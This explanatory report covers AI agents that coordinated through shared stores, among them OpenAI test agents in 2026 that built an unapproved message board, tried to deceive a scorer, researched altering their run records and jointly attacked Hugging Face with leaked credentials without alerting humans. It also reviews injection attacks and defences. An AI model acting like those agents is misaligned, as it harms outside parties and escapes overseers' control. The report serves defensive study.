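| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
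| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

More expensive models did not consistently coordinate more. In most worlds, agents running GPT-5 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, read data written by other agents. Agents running Google's Pro model never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did so far more often than Claude Sonnet 5 agents.

The models differed mainly in whether they saved their half. Across both labs, a list of keys showed an agent another agent's entry in 501 worlds, and in 493 of them an agent then read an entry that another had written. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, even Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had never written its half in the original lab, found and used them in all 50 worlds.

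Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that operators cannot rely on agents not coordinating just because their model seldom writes to the store. The seeded test supports this, since a single agent that does write, or a file left by another program, could provide what the other agents need to coordinate.

But 493 of 501 is probably higher than the rate in an ordinary cache. Agent 0's task listed C_A as something it needed, and the store had a key called C_A. In the original lab, 396 of 615 cross-agent reads used a key named in the task. In an ordinary cache, agents might miss a useful entry among thousands of unrelated files, or not recognize what its name meant.

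### A replication that exposed measurement problems

A second researcher at the same university rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original software. Before comparing results, the two sides exchanged hashes of their files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes, so neither side could alter its data or analysis unnoticed after seeing the other's results.

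They did not completely follow the planned order. The original lab produced most of its final data after its researcher had seen some early figures from the replication. The tests of the private store and the recheck clause came later and followed the plan, so the main causal results do not depend on the earlier data.

The replicator first used new wording that told each agent the other value was "not given". With GPT-6 Astra, cross-agent reads still occurred in 41 of 50 worlds, but the agents jointly succeeded in only 13. With the original wording, they jointly succeeded in all 50. The new wording may have weakened the effect, but the replicator had also used a lower reasoning setting for this model in the first phase.

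The software that interpreted replies caused a larger distortion. In the first phase, it accepted a reply only if the whole text was one object in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before the object, so the software rejected 309 of its replies, which eliminated all 50 of its worlds. A more tolerant rule would have accepted 308 of those replies. The next phase used such a rule with the original wording, and Haiku then had cross-agent reads in every world.

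The replication excluded 49 of GPT-5.4's 50 worlds because the model put several actions in one reply. It never did this in the original lab, which sent its requests through a different service. GPT-5.4 Mini did the same in the later tests, and in one condition, half of the rejected replies began with a write to the store. The exclusions therefore removed many agents that were about to share something, which helps explain why the replication found cross-agent reads in 6 of 29 worlds, while the original lab found them in 33 of 50.

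Other errors made coordination look more common than it was. In the replicator's first phase, GPT-5 Nano had cross-agent reads in 17 worlds but no joint successes. Its agents never listed the keys. They saved their work under names such as "calc" and "temp", and sometimes another agent had overwritten it by the time they read it back. Excluding reads of keys that the reader had also written reduced the count from 17 worlds to two.

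### Access, influence and intent

The experiment bears on three separate claims:

- **Access:** information passed from one agent to another.
- **Influence:** the information changed what the receiving agent did.
- **Intent:** an agent wrote something so that another agent would read it, or read something in order to cooperate.

Agent 1 read agent 3's 77 but submitted the answer it had already calculated, which shows why access and influence need separate measures.

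Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, made a similar distinction for agents that learn to send signals. "Positive signaling" means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. "Positive listening" means that a message changes the receiver's behaviour, which they write as

distance between π(o, m) and π(o, 0) > 0

Here π(o, m) is what the receiver would do after observing *o* and receiving message *m*, and 0 stands for no message. Neither definition requires intent. Agent 0's entry of 34 depended on the number in its task, so it meets the definition of signalling even if agent 0 saved the entry only for its own use.

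The step logs show access directly. For the pair, the private store also shows influence, because removing the other agent's entry and keeping everything else the same eliminated joint success.

The study does not establish that the agents intended others to read what they wrote. Abrahamsson and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra's agents wrote about as often in private stores as in shared ones, as an agent keeping its own notes would. But this is weak evidence against intent, because the two kinds of store looked identical to the agents when they first wrote. An agent writing for others would also have written equally often in both.

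The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. In the original main study, 381 agents were in pairs that made a cross-agent read, and only 21 of them referred to another party. Fourteen of the 21 ran Claude Haiku 4.5, including one that expected a value to be in the cache "from another worker". None of the 100 agents running GPT-6 Astra mentioned another party. Most of the agents described looking up a variable named in their task. Recorded reasoning may omit some of what led to an action, but it gives little reason to describe these agents as a team.

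### When agents know or suspect that others are present

In other experiments, agents did write to each other. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, had groups of five identical agents predict hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of samples. In the prompt, they told the agents about a message board but did not mention other agents or ask for cooperation.

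With eight samples per function, GPT-6 Astra's groups posted about 35 messages per run, while three of the four Claude models posted none. Gemini 4 Argon's score rose the most with the board, from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to "HOLD" their queries until it had some results, and they waited. Claude Fable 5.1 mostly posted summaries after solving the problems alone, and other agents rarely read them.

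Eichhorn and colleagues also tried an unannounced shared folder. When it contained a note from a fictitious agent asking to exchange data, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote messages in every run with four or eight samples per function. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. This fits the Tampere result if the agents in that study were mostly keeping notes. An exchange can begin unintentionally if agents have a reason to save their work and another agent finds it.

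Explicitly telling agents to share can make a group much more capable. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) told agents about their peers and asked them to publish findings in a common directory. Teams of five solved unfamiliar puzzle games 8.0 percent of the time, a rate that took about 33 independent agents to match.

But cooperating well on request may be different from leaving useful notes unprompted. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested agents in a survival game that required teamwork. GPT-5.4 did well on its individual tasks but much worse on coordination, although it had cross-agent reads in all 50 of its worlds in the original Tampere lab. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

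All four agents in each Tampere world also ran the same model, which may have made their notes easier for each other to use. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) describes a game in which one player can use a light to tell the other whether it has seen a cat or a dog. Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Newer models have partly overcome this problem. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) found that coding agents could write game-playing programs that worked well with partners from other model families. Those agents knew they would have a partner, so it remains untested whether different models would use each other's notes from a store that each was told was its own.

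## The message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026

In the controlled test, most of the agents seemed to be keeping notes for themselves, which other agents then found. Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 went much further by asking strangers for help, handing out work and making rules for one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to cooperate or to attack it.

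Two accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first notes in spring to the company's response. The other account, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examines how the agents reasoned and worked together. A researcher at Redwood Research helped METR with the study.

### Isolated agents and one package store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a piece of software and a flaw in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off some safeguards that its public products have. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. In July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

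Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. The second figure may be lower because an agent can sometimes get the right flag by another route.

The sandboxes shared one service. OpenAI let agents install software from Artifactory, a package store that it ran on its own computers. Artifactory does not keep its users' activity apart, so an agent could see traces of what others had fetched.

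About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that METR calls HPIM, short for "highly persistent internal model". The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained HPIM to keep working at hard problems and to collaborate with other agents.

### The first board and the warnings about it

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | In a training run, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it |
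| May 13 | Other agents discover such notes, and a message board begins to form |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using the board |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to ExploitGym agents that are using Artifactory as a message board |
| July 5 | OpenAI shuts down Artifactory after agent traffic has made it unavailable |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt, empty Artifactory |
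| July 8 | Agents start a new board |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

The agent that left the May 12 note did not expect much from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the agent's reasoning, in which it considered asking whether anyone had the file and added "but likely no".

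OpenAI's staff therefore had three chances to recognize the board's danger before the attack: in late May, after the June alert and during the July shutdown. After the June alert, the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. Despite the sighting in May, the leaders who handled the July shutdown did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance. They treated the episode as a security breach, removed the credentials agents had shared and blocked the weaknesses they had found.

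Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages as a side effect, but did not remove what HPIM had already learned in training, which OpenAI had run during the weeks when the first board was in use.

OpenAI was slow to recognize its own part in the attack. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data.

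### From one request to 1,200 agents

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the main July board. It had discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory's cache. Seven hours later it concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. It had noticed other agents using the same Artifactory, so it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas.

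Any agent that listed the cache could read the name and reply by creating another folder. Agents began their messages with "zz" because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top.

| Time since the first message | Agents posting | What they had posted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 messages |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 messages |
| By the end of July 13 | About 1,200 | Over 70,000 messages and files |

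Word of mouth accounted for only part of this growth. OpenAI launched more groups of agents on July 10 and 11, and each launch brought new readers. Agents also found the board without an invitation, because any agent that looked through the cache would come across it.

Most of the messages were ordinary for a shared blackboard. METR sorted them by patterns in their wording. Three kinds of message made up 63,363 of the total. Of these, 59 percent shared information or ideas, 30 percent asked questions or made requests, and 11 percent reported results. Another 3,810 dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

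The board soon became too long to read comfortably, which is the problem ScaleMAS was designed to avoid. On July 9, an agent created a folder as a personal mailbox so that replies would not get lost in the main list, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, had the same idea and told others how to use it. Another agent later inspected one of these mailboxes and copied the pattern. METR counted 19,504 entries that used mailboxes by July 13. No designer had set up the convention, and agents could learn it by looking at the folders.

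### A correct answer that agents were afraid to submit

The agents solved their original problem quickly. Within an hour of the first message, one of them suggested that published information about ExploitGym was enough to calculate the flag for any task. Another agent extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. Greenblatt writes in *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours.

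The agents didn't think it would work. According to the ExploitGym paper and its public code, a scorer checks whether an agent has the right flag and whether it used the intended flaw to get it. The agents' instructions contained a similar warning. Agents told each other that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained without using the intended flaw.

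OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive a scorer that did not exist, including by researching how to alter the records of their own runs. OpenAI reports that this did not improve their scores.

Agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find the flag in that agent's record and fail it. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

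The agents could correct other mistakes. When some sandboxes crashed and restarted, one agent blamed a shortage of memory. Fewer agents accepted this explanation after others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. Another agent predicted when the next restarts would come and told a team to prepare, but others quickly pointed out that the prediction was wrong.

No agent could test the belief about the scorer this way, because a run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so no agent could come back and post its score. Some tried to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished. The most any of them got was the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

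Tracing the claim to its source would not have exposed the error either. The source was a real paper that accurately described the public version of the test, so an agent would also have needed to know that OpenAI was using a different version. Repetition on the board may have made agents more confident in the claim, but they had reasonable grounds for it from the start.

### A coordinator and its recruits

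On the morning of July 9, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board. The newcomer had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 posted its notes so that the newcomer could take over. The newcomer became the board's main coordinator, and reasoned that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything".

METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 percent on the first day to about 5 percent by July 11, when other coordinators had become busier. These figures are uncertain because METR had to combine two ways of counting assignments.

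Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of them on, so its influence extended beyond its own messages. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator, which is compatible with a true share of about 17 to 48 percent.

One stuck agent's request had become a shared goal of deceiving the scorer. Agents with unrelated tasks worked on it because a general method would have helped them all.

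Some of the experiments could wreck the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinator often made a long-running agent a "recruiter", whose job was to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Agents responded in different ways:

- An agent known as 53927 agreed to try something that might crash its sandbox and promised to report back. It never did. The others waited, decided that it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test.
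- KAM1196A promised to take part in another experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result would help hundreds. KAM1196A reasoned that its "gut" was against it but decided to go ahead. METR did not confirm that it did.
- The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer withdrew minutes before its own submission, because it judged the risk to its task too great for the likely benefit.

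METR describes this willingness to take risks for others as altruism towards peers, and some agents used the word "altruism" in their reasoning. But many volunteers thought they had little to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it was poisoned. It was wrong, because it could still have submitted its flag. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer led them to take up the shared project and also to think they had little to lose by sacrificing a run for it.

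### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

The board had no scheduler to decide who acted next, and nothing stopped two agents from changing the same file, so the agents developed a small vocabulary to coordinate. An "owner" was responsible for a job or a shared file. Agents wrote HOLD to tell others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, GO to give permission, and VETO to block a proposal.

This could work well. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but was not supposed to write to that location. It checked how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked it and agreed to leave the file alone.

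At other times the rules did little to restrain the agents. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. During the attack, an agent complained that another had ignored its team's requests to pause and was blocking the team's queue.

Messages on the board had only as much authority as their readers gave them, and any agent could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

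A GO could also lead an agent to override its own doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its instructions did not cover harm to an outside company. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses the case to show that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

### How most of the board turned to Hugging Face

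The attack grew out of the work on the scorer. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain records of earlier test runs, and asked on the board for a way to access it. The next day, an agent called 38148c found and posted login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet.

This was a side project until early on July 11, when agent 38148c confirmed that it could read files on one of Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it. A third stopped its current task, raised an alert and set up a place on the board for the new work.

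Participation in the attack among agents on the board rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined it. Some may have taken part only briefly, but by that afternoon most of the board's messages were about Hugging Face.

One confirmed result had made a single line of work look better than all the others, much as the wrong phrase did on the Hearsay-II nodes. No scheduler reserved any effort for the alternatives.

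METR had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials and infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
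| Restarting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most agents apparently joined because they read about a promising result and saw a use for it, which is how contributors to a blackboard are supposed to find work. An order to stop might therefore have had little effect if it was sent only to the coordinators.

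OpenAI's technical report treats the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas METR's labels suggest that about 60 percent of these agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 percent wanted solutions or records. The investigators told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents could already generate the answer to any task, which supports METR's reading. However, METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not check the labels closely.

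Some agents also hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to their test. The coordinator assigned other agents to look for a connection. They found no evidence of one, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest.

The attack ended because the agents stopped running or were locked out, not because they decided to stop. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

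### Objections, and silence towards people

The board made the attack possible and also made it look normal. Many agents still recognized that it was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One took no part in another agent's uploads to Hugging Face because it decided they were malicious. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to.

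In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset first asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c, which had found the credentials and opened the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The custom of asking the board had helped the agents organize the attack, and it stopped this part of it only because the first agent chose to ask and one of the attackers objected.

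No agent is known to have warned a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. Some reported to the board instead, as though it were the proper authority. For instance, when one agent saw a private key in some logs, it called on the other agents to contain the leak.

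### How far the investigation could see

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigation did not cover the notes from May, the later activity inside OpenAI's systems, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, apart from the removals it marks, OpenAI cut nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

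The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. OpenAI supplied a copy of the main board and the transcripts of agents that had interacted with it. To test how complete these were, METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents whose transcripts it had. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR believes it had records of a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity.

METR's account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR found that these readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. It warns that their summaries may be too charitable or make the cooperation look more impressive than it was. METR did not catch them lying but was not confident that it would have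 noticed if they had.

METR also could not run HPIM, because OpenAI had blocked access to the model. The investigators could describe the agents' behavior but could not test its causes by changing one condition at a time.

### Why agents with separate tasks worked together

OpenAI trains its models to split up work through an official tool and sells products that do so, and it does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. In its view, the trouble came when agents with different tasks used a channel that nobody had approved and took on each other's goals. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that he was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together. His company hosts spaces where people can send their agents to coordinate on a shared message board.

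OpenAI thinks the teamwork its agents learned in training carried over to situations where it had not enabled the official tool. It reviewed one training run that contributed to HPIM. Unauthorized communication stayed about as common during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. It often began when an agent saved a note for its own use and another agent found it, as in the controlled test. The timing fits OpenAI's explanation, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model that was not trained in teamwork.

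Persistence may matter as much. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to take part in the board. However, agents that run longer have more time to come across a board, and agents with hard tasks tend to run longer. The pattern alone is not enough to tell whether agents took part because they were persistent, had more time or had harder tasks.

The evidence is strongest for impossible tasks as a cause. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks came up. This explains why agents looked for help, but not why they stayed to work on other agents' problems or why so few refused to attack an outside company.

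These explanations are compatible, and OpenAI combines them. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, persistent models and persuasive messages from peers together. The attack may have been rare, but agents built boards repeatedly. They had built one in May, and on July 8 they started two within about five hours. The agent that started the second did not know of the first. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May.

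The entries also outlasted the agents that wrote them. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the cache and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

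## Which safeguards work on a shared store

After the shutdown in early July 2026, OpenAI restricted the kinds of requests its agents could send to the package store. The agents could still create folders whose names other agents could read, which was enough to make a new message board.

Safeguards can control who has access to the store, what they may write, what a reader sees, what the reader may do as a result, and what operators record.

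### A false note on an unprotected board

Suppose four agents handle a company's bills and share one board. A research agent looks up suppliers on the web, a records agent maintains their details, a reporting agent writes summaries, and a payment agent pays invoices.

1. The research agent finds a web page announcing that a supplier has a new bank account. The page is a fake, but the agent believes it and posts the account number.
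2. The records agent copies the number into the supplier's record and posts that the record is up to date.
3. The reporting agent writes "new bank account confirmed" in its summary.
4. The payment agent finds three entries that agree, and pays a $20,000 invoice into the new account.

The note contains no hidden command, so a filter for injected instructions would find nothing. Each agent did its ordinary job with the information it had.

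### Who can reach the store

The most reliable safeguard is to give agents separate stores. When Abrahamsson and colleagues did this without changing the prompt, the paired agents never solved their joint problem. The researchers advise operators to treat any shared state as a communication channel, and to separate it, log it and divide it into namespaces, which are sections reserved for one agent or project. In their published example, namespaces would have stopped one agent from overwriting another's answer, but namespaces don't keep information private unless the store also restricts who may read each section.

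Separating agents does little harm when their tasks are unrelated, as in OpenAI's hacking test. It does more harm when they work as a team, as it did to the ScaleMAS agents when each could read only its own notes.

Small boards, like those in Terrarium, are a compromise. The design by Nakamura and colleagues also lets a sender choose who receives each message. In the earlier example, cutting the number of agents who read an injected entry from 49 to four would lower the expected uptake from 2.45 agents to 0.2. But an agent that belongs to two boards can carry an entry from one to the other. Even if the research and payment agents used different boards, the false account number could still reach the payment agent through a records agent that used both.

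Access rules also have to cover every route into the store. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports a live test of MemClaw, a commercial memory service that divides each customer's memory among groups of agents. One agent's trust level was too low to read other groups' entries, but the service returned one when the agent requested it by its identifier, because the software checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The operator fixed this the next day, and the service then refused all 36 forbidden reads and allowed all 36 permitted ones.

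In 44 percent of 164 attempts, a search limited to one group returned another group's secret. A separate test of 80 searches by outsiders found no leaks.

### What agents may write

A store can reject an entry before any agent reads it, most simply by checking the entry's form. ScaleMAS rejects a message with a missing or unexplained reference, and Qi and colleagues also limit the main text to 256 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the task. A length limit makes it harder to overflow agents' context windows, as attackers did in Terrarium. These checks need little computation, but a false entry can pass them. For example, the research agent's reference to the fake web page would be valid because the page exists.

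Stricter checks look at an entry's content and origin. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a memory when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from a private store into the shared one, and when another agent reuses it. Fixed rules calculate a risk score from eight signals, such as an outside origin, earlier handoffs between agents, and phrases that tell the reader which answer to choose. No language model does the scoring, so text claiming that an entry is trustworthy doesn't lower its score. The check before the shared store is the strictest, because it has the lowest cutoff for risk and refuses anything marked as coming from outside, whatever its score.

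In most of the tests, three of eight agents were malicious. One comparison, with a Gemma model choosing actions in simulated apps, separated the effects of the parts:

| Version of the guard | Tasks the group got right | Honest agents' answers that were wrong after retrieving a poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| All gates | 88.4 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Filtering at retrieval only | 65.0 percent | 21.6 percent |
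| All gates, but no feedback on whether answers were correct | 67.7 percent | 16.3 percent |

The first two rows support checking entries before they enter the shared store as well as when agents read them. In another test, the gate to the shared store mattered most, and removing it lowered the group's success from 73.6 to 60.0 percent. The third row seriously qualifies the first two, because the full guard learned from the benchmark whether each answer was correct and lowered its trust in the memories behind wrong answers, and few operators have an answer key to use this way.

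The guard was also much less effective in some settings. With 50 agents, it reduced the share of damaged answers only from 24.3 to 21.8 percent. The attackers did not know about the guard, and Xiong and colleagues warn that forged records of origin could get past it. Without an attack, the guard did little harm, with changes in success ranging from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7 across ten comparisons.

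Write checks can also keep out corrections. "The database is up" looks almost the same as "the database is down", so software that removes near-duplicates may reject the second entry. In MemClaw's test on contradictory facts, the duplicate check rejected 206 of 400 entries. Some were repetitive test data, but others were contradictions that the service should have examined. In all 90 cases where both sides of a contradiction got in, the service marked the older one as outdated. Its most thorough processing took a median of 1.8 seconds per entry.

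### What a reader sees

Agents can judge an entry better if they know who wrote it. An agent can easily fake a name it types, so the store should add the name instead. MemClaw works out an agent's identity from its login and discards any name the agent supplies. This requires a separate login for each agent. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login to the package store, so the login could not show which agent had written an entry.

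MemClaw's testers also traced 50 chains of four linked entries back to the first entry. They recovered every chain, with the right author at each step, in about 1.2 seconds per chain. But the service supplied only the author's name, and the agents that wrote the entries supplied the links, so an agent that could not pose as another could still cite the wrong evidence.

A digital signature can identify an entry's author even when readers don't trust the store. The author uses a private key to produce a code from the entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. This would stop an impostor from posting as the research agent. It would not help with the false account number, because the research agent wrote that note. It also would not help if injected text took over an agent, because the agent would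 still sign with a valid key.

Signatures alone did not make the July 2026 board safe. At least 19 agents had posted public keys by the end of July 13, and the board held 429 signed messages. The first agent to sign was coordinating part of the attack on Hugging Face, and it used signatures for HOLD, GO and VETO messages. A valid signature on a GO proved which agent had given permission, but that agent had no authority to permit an attack. To check authority, readers also need a list, kept by the operator, of what each key holder may order. These checks work only if readers perform them, and at least one agent on the board acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

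Filters hide suspicious text from the agent that would read it. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of one filter, PIGuard, on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of injections from under 10 percent to zero, but it also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Attacks generated with the filter in place succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, more often than the fixed set had without the filter.

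Filters can also miss harmful entries in shared memory. *SMSR* points out that stored records also serve as examples for the model to imitate. An entry can therefore steer an agent that reads it without containing anything that looks like a command.

### What a reader may do with an entry

Some bad entries will still mislead agents, so other defences limit what a misled agent can do. Information-flow control labels data, for example as "untrusted", and copies the label to everything derived from it. Ordinary software outside the model checks the labels before any important action. The false account number would keep its label as it was copied from the web page to the board and then to the supplier's record, and the software would block payments to that account until they were approved.

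Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare several defences that work outside the model. Their developers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected text:

- CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. No injection of the type it was designed for succeeded. The agent completed 77 percent of tasks, against 84 percent without the defence, and used almost three times as many tokens.
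- Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the task requires. It cut successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent.

Those attacks predated the defences. Narisetty and colleagues point to twelve earlier defences that tried to make the model resist injections or to detect them. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Other researchers then designed attacks against each defence, and these succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

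Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attack written to get around it. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent. The tailored attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one handwritten attack template on one weak model.

Labels are useful only if they stay attached to the data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that supply false data instead of commands. They succeeded 23.1 percent of the time against CaMeL's normal version, because its software dropped the label when a model extracted values from a tool's output. A blackboard entry could lose its label in the same way whenever an agent restates it in its own words. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that FIDES, another of the defences they compare, treats data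 as trusted if someone forgets to label it. A shared store should treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

Labelling too many entries as untrusted is also a problem. If an agent reads one untrusted entry, a cautious system marks everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted. On a busy board, nearly every entry could soon carry the label, and no agent could do anything sensitive. *Sightline* (2026) describes a way to estimate which inputs influenced an action. In a test with a Qwen3-8B agent, the method removed half of the unnecessary labels and kept the labels on almost all the actions that carried out an attack.

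### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the rules centrally and individual programs cannot waive them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to LLM agents with a system called SEAgent. It labels every agent and database as trusted or unverified, and every tool by how sensitive it is. As the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has flowed. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path that led to it against the rules. One rule blocks any path that starts at an unverified agent and ends at a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents are in between.

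In an example used to explain SEAgent, a user installs a web-browsing agent that contains hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked. The browsing agent can't open the door, so it asks a trusted agent that controls the lock. This is a "confused deputy" attack, in which a program that has permission to do something does it for a program that doesn't. SEAgent blocks the action because the chain of requests began with an unverified agent. A similar rule could have stopped the leak of customer records in the earlier sales-report example.

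No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks. On one of them, AgentDojo, attacks on the same agent without protection succeeded 39 percent of the time. SEAgent wrongly blocked 5 percent of the ordinary tasks that needed three or more tools, and none that needed fewer. It blocked two tasks in all, each after a Wikipedia lookup, which it treated as unverified. In another test on short tasks, SEAgent with its memory component switched on used about a third more tokens and took 3 to 6 seconds instead of about 2.

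There is less evidence for groups of agents. Ji and colleagues tested the confused-deputy defence on case studies, and they switched off the rules when they measured performance on multi-agent tasks. The labels also don't change while the system runs, which would be awkward for a shared board. If the whole board counts as unverified because one agent posts web text there, every agent that reads it loses its sensitive tools. If the board counts as trusted, the web text reaches agents that can still use those tools. Labels on individual entries would be more practical.

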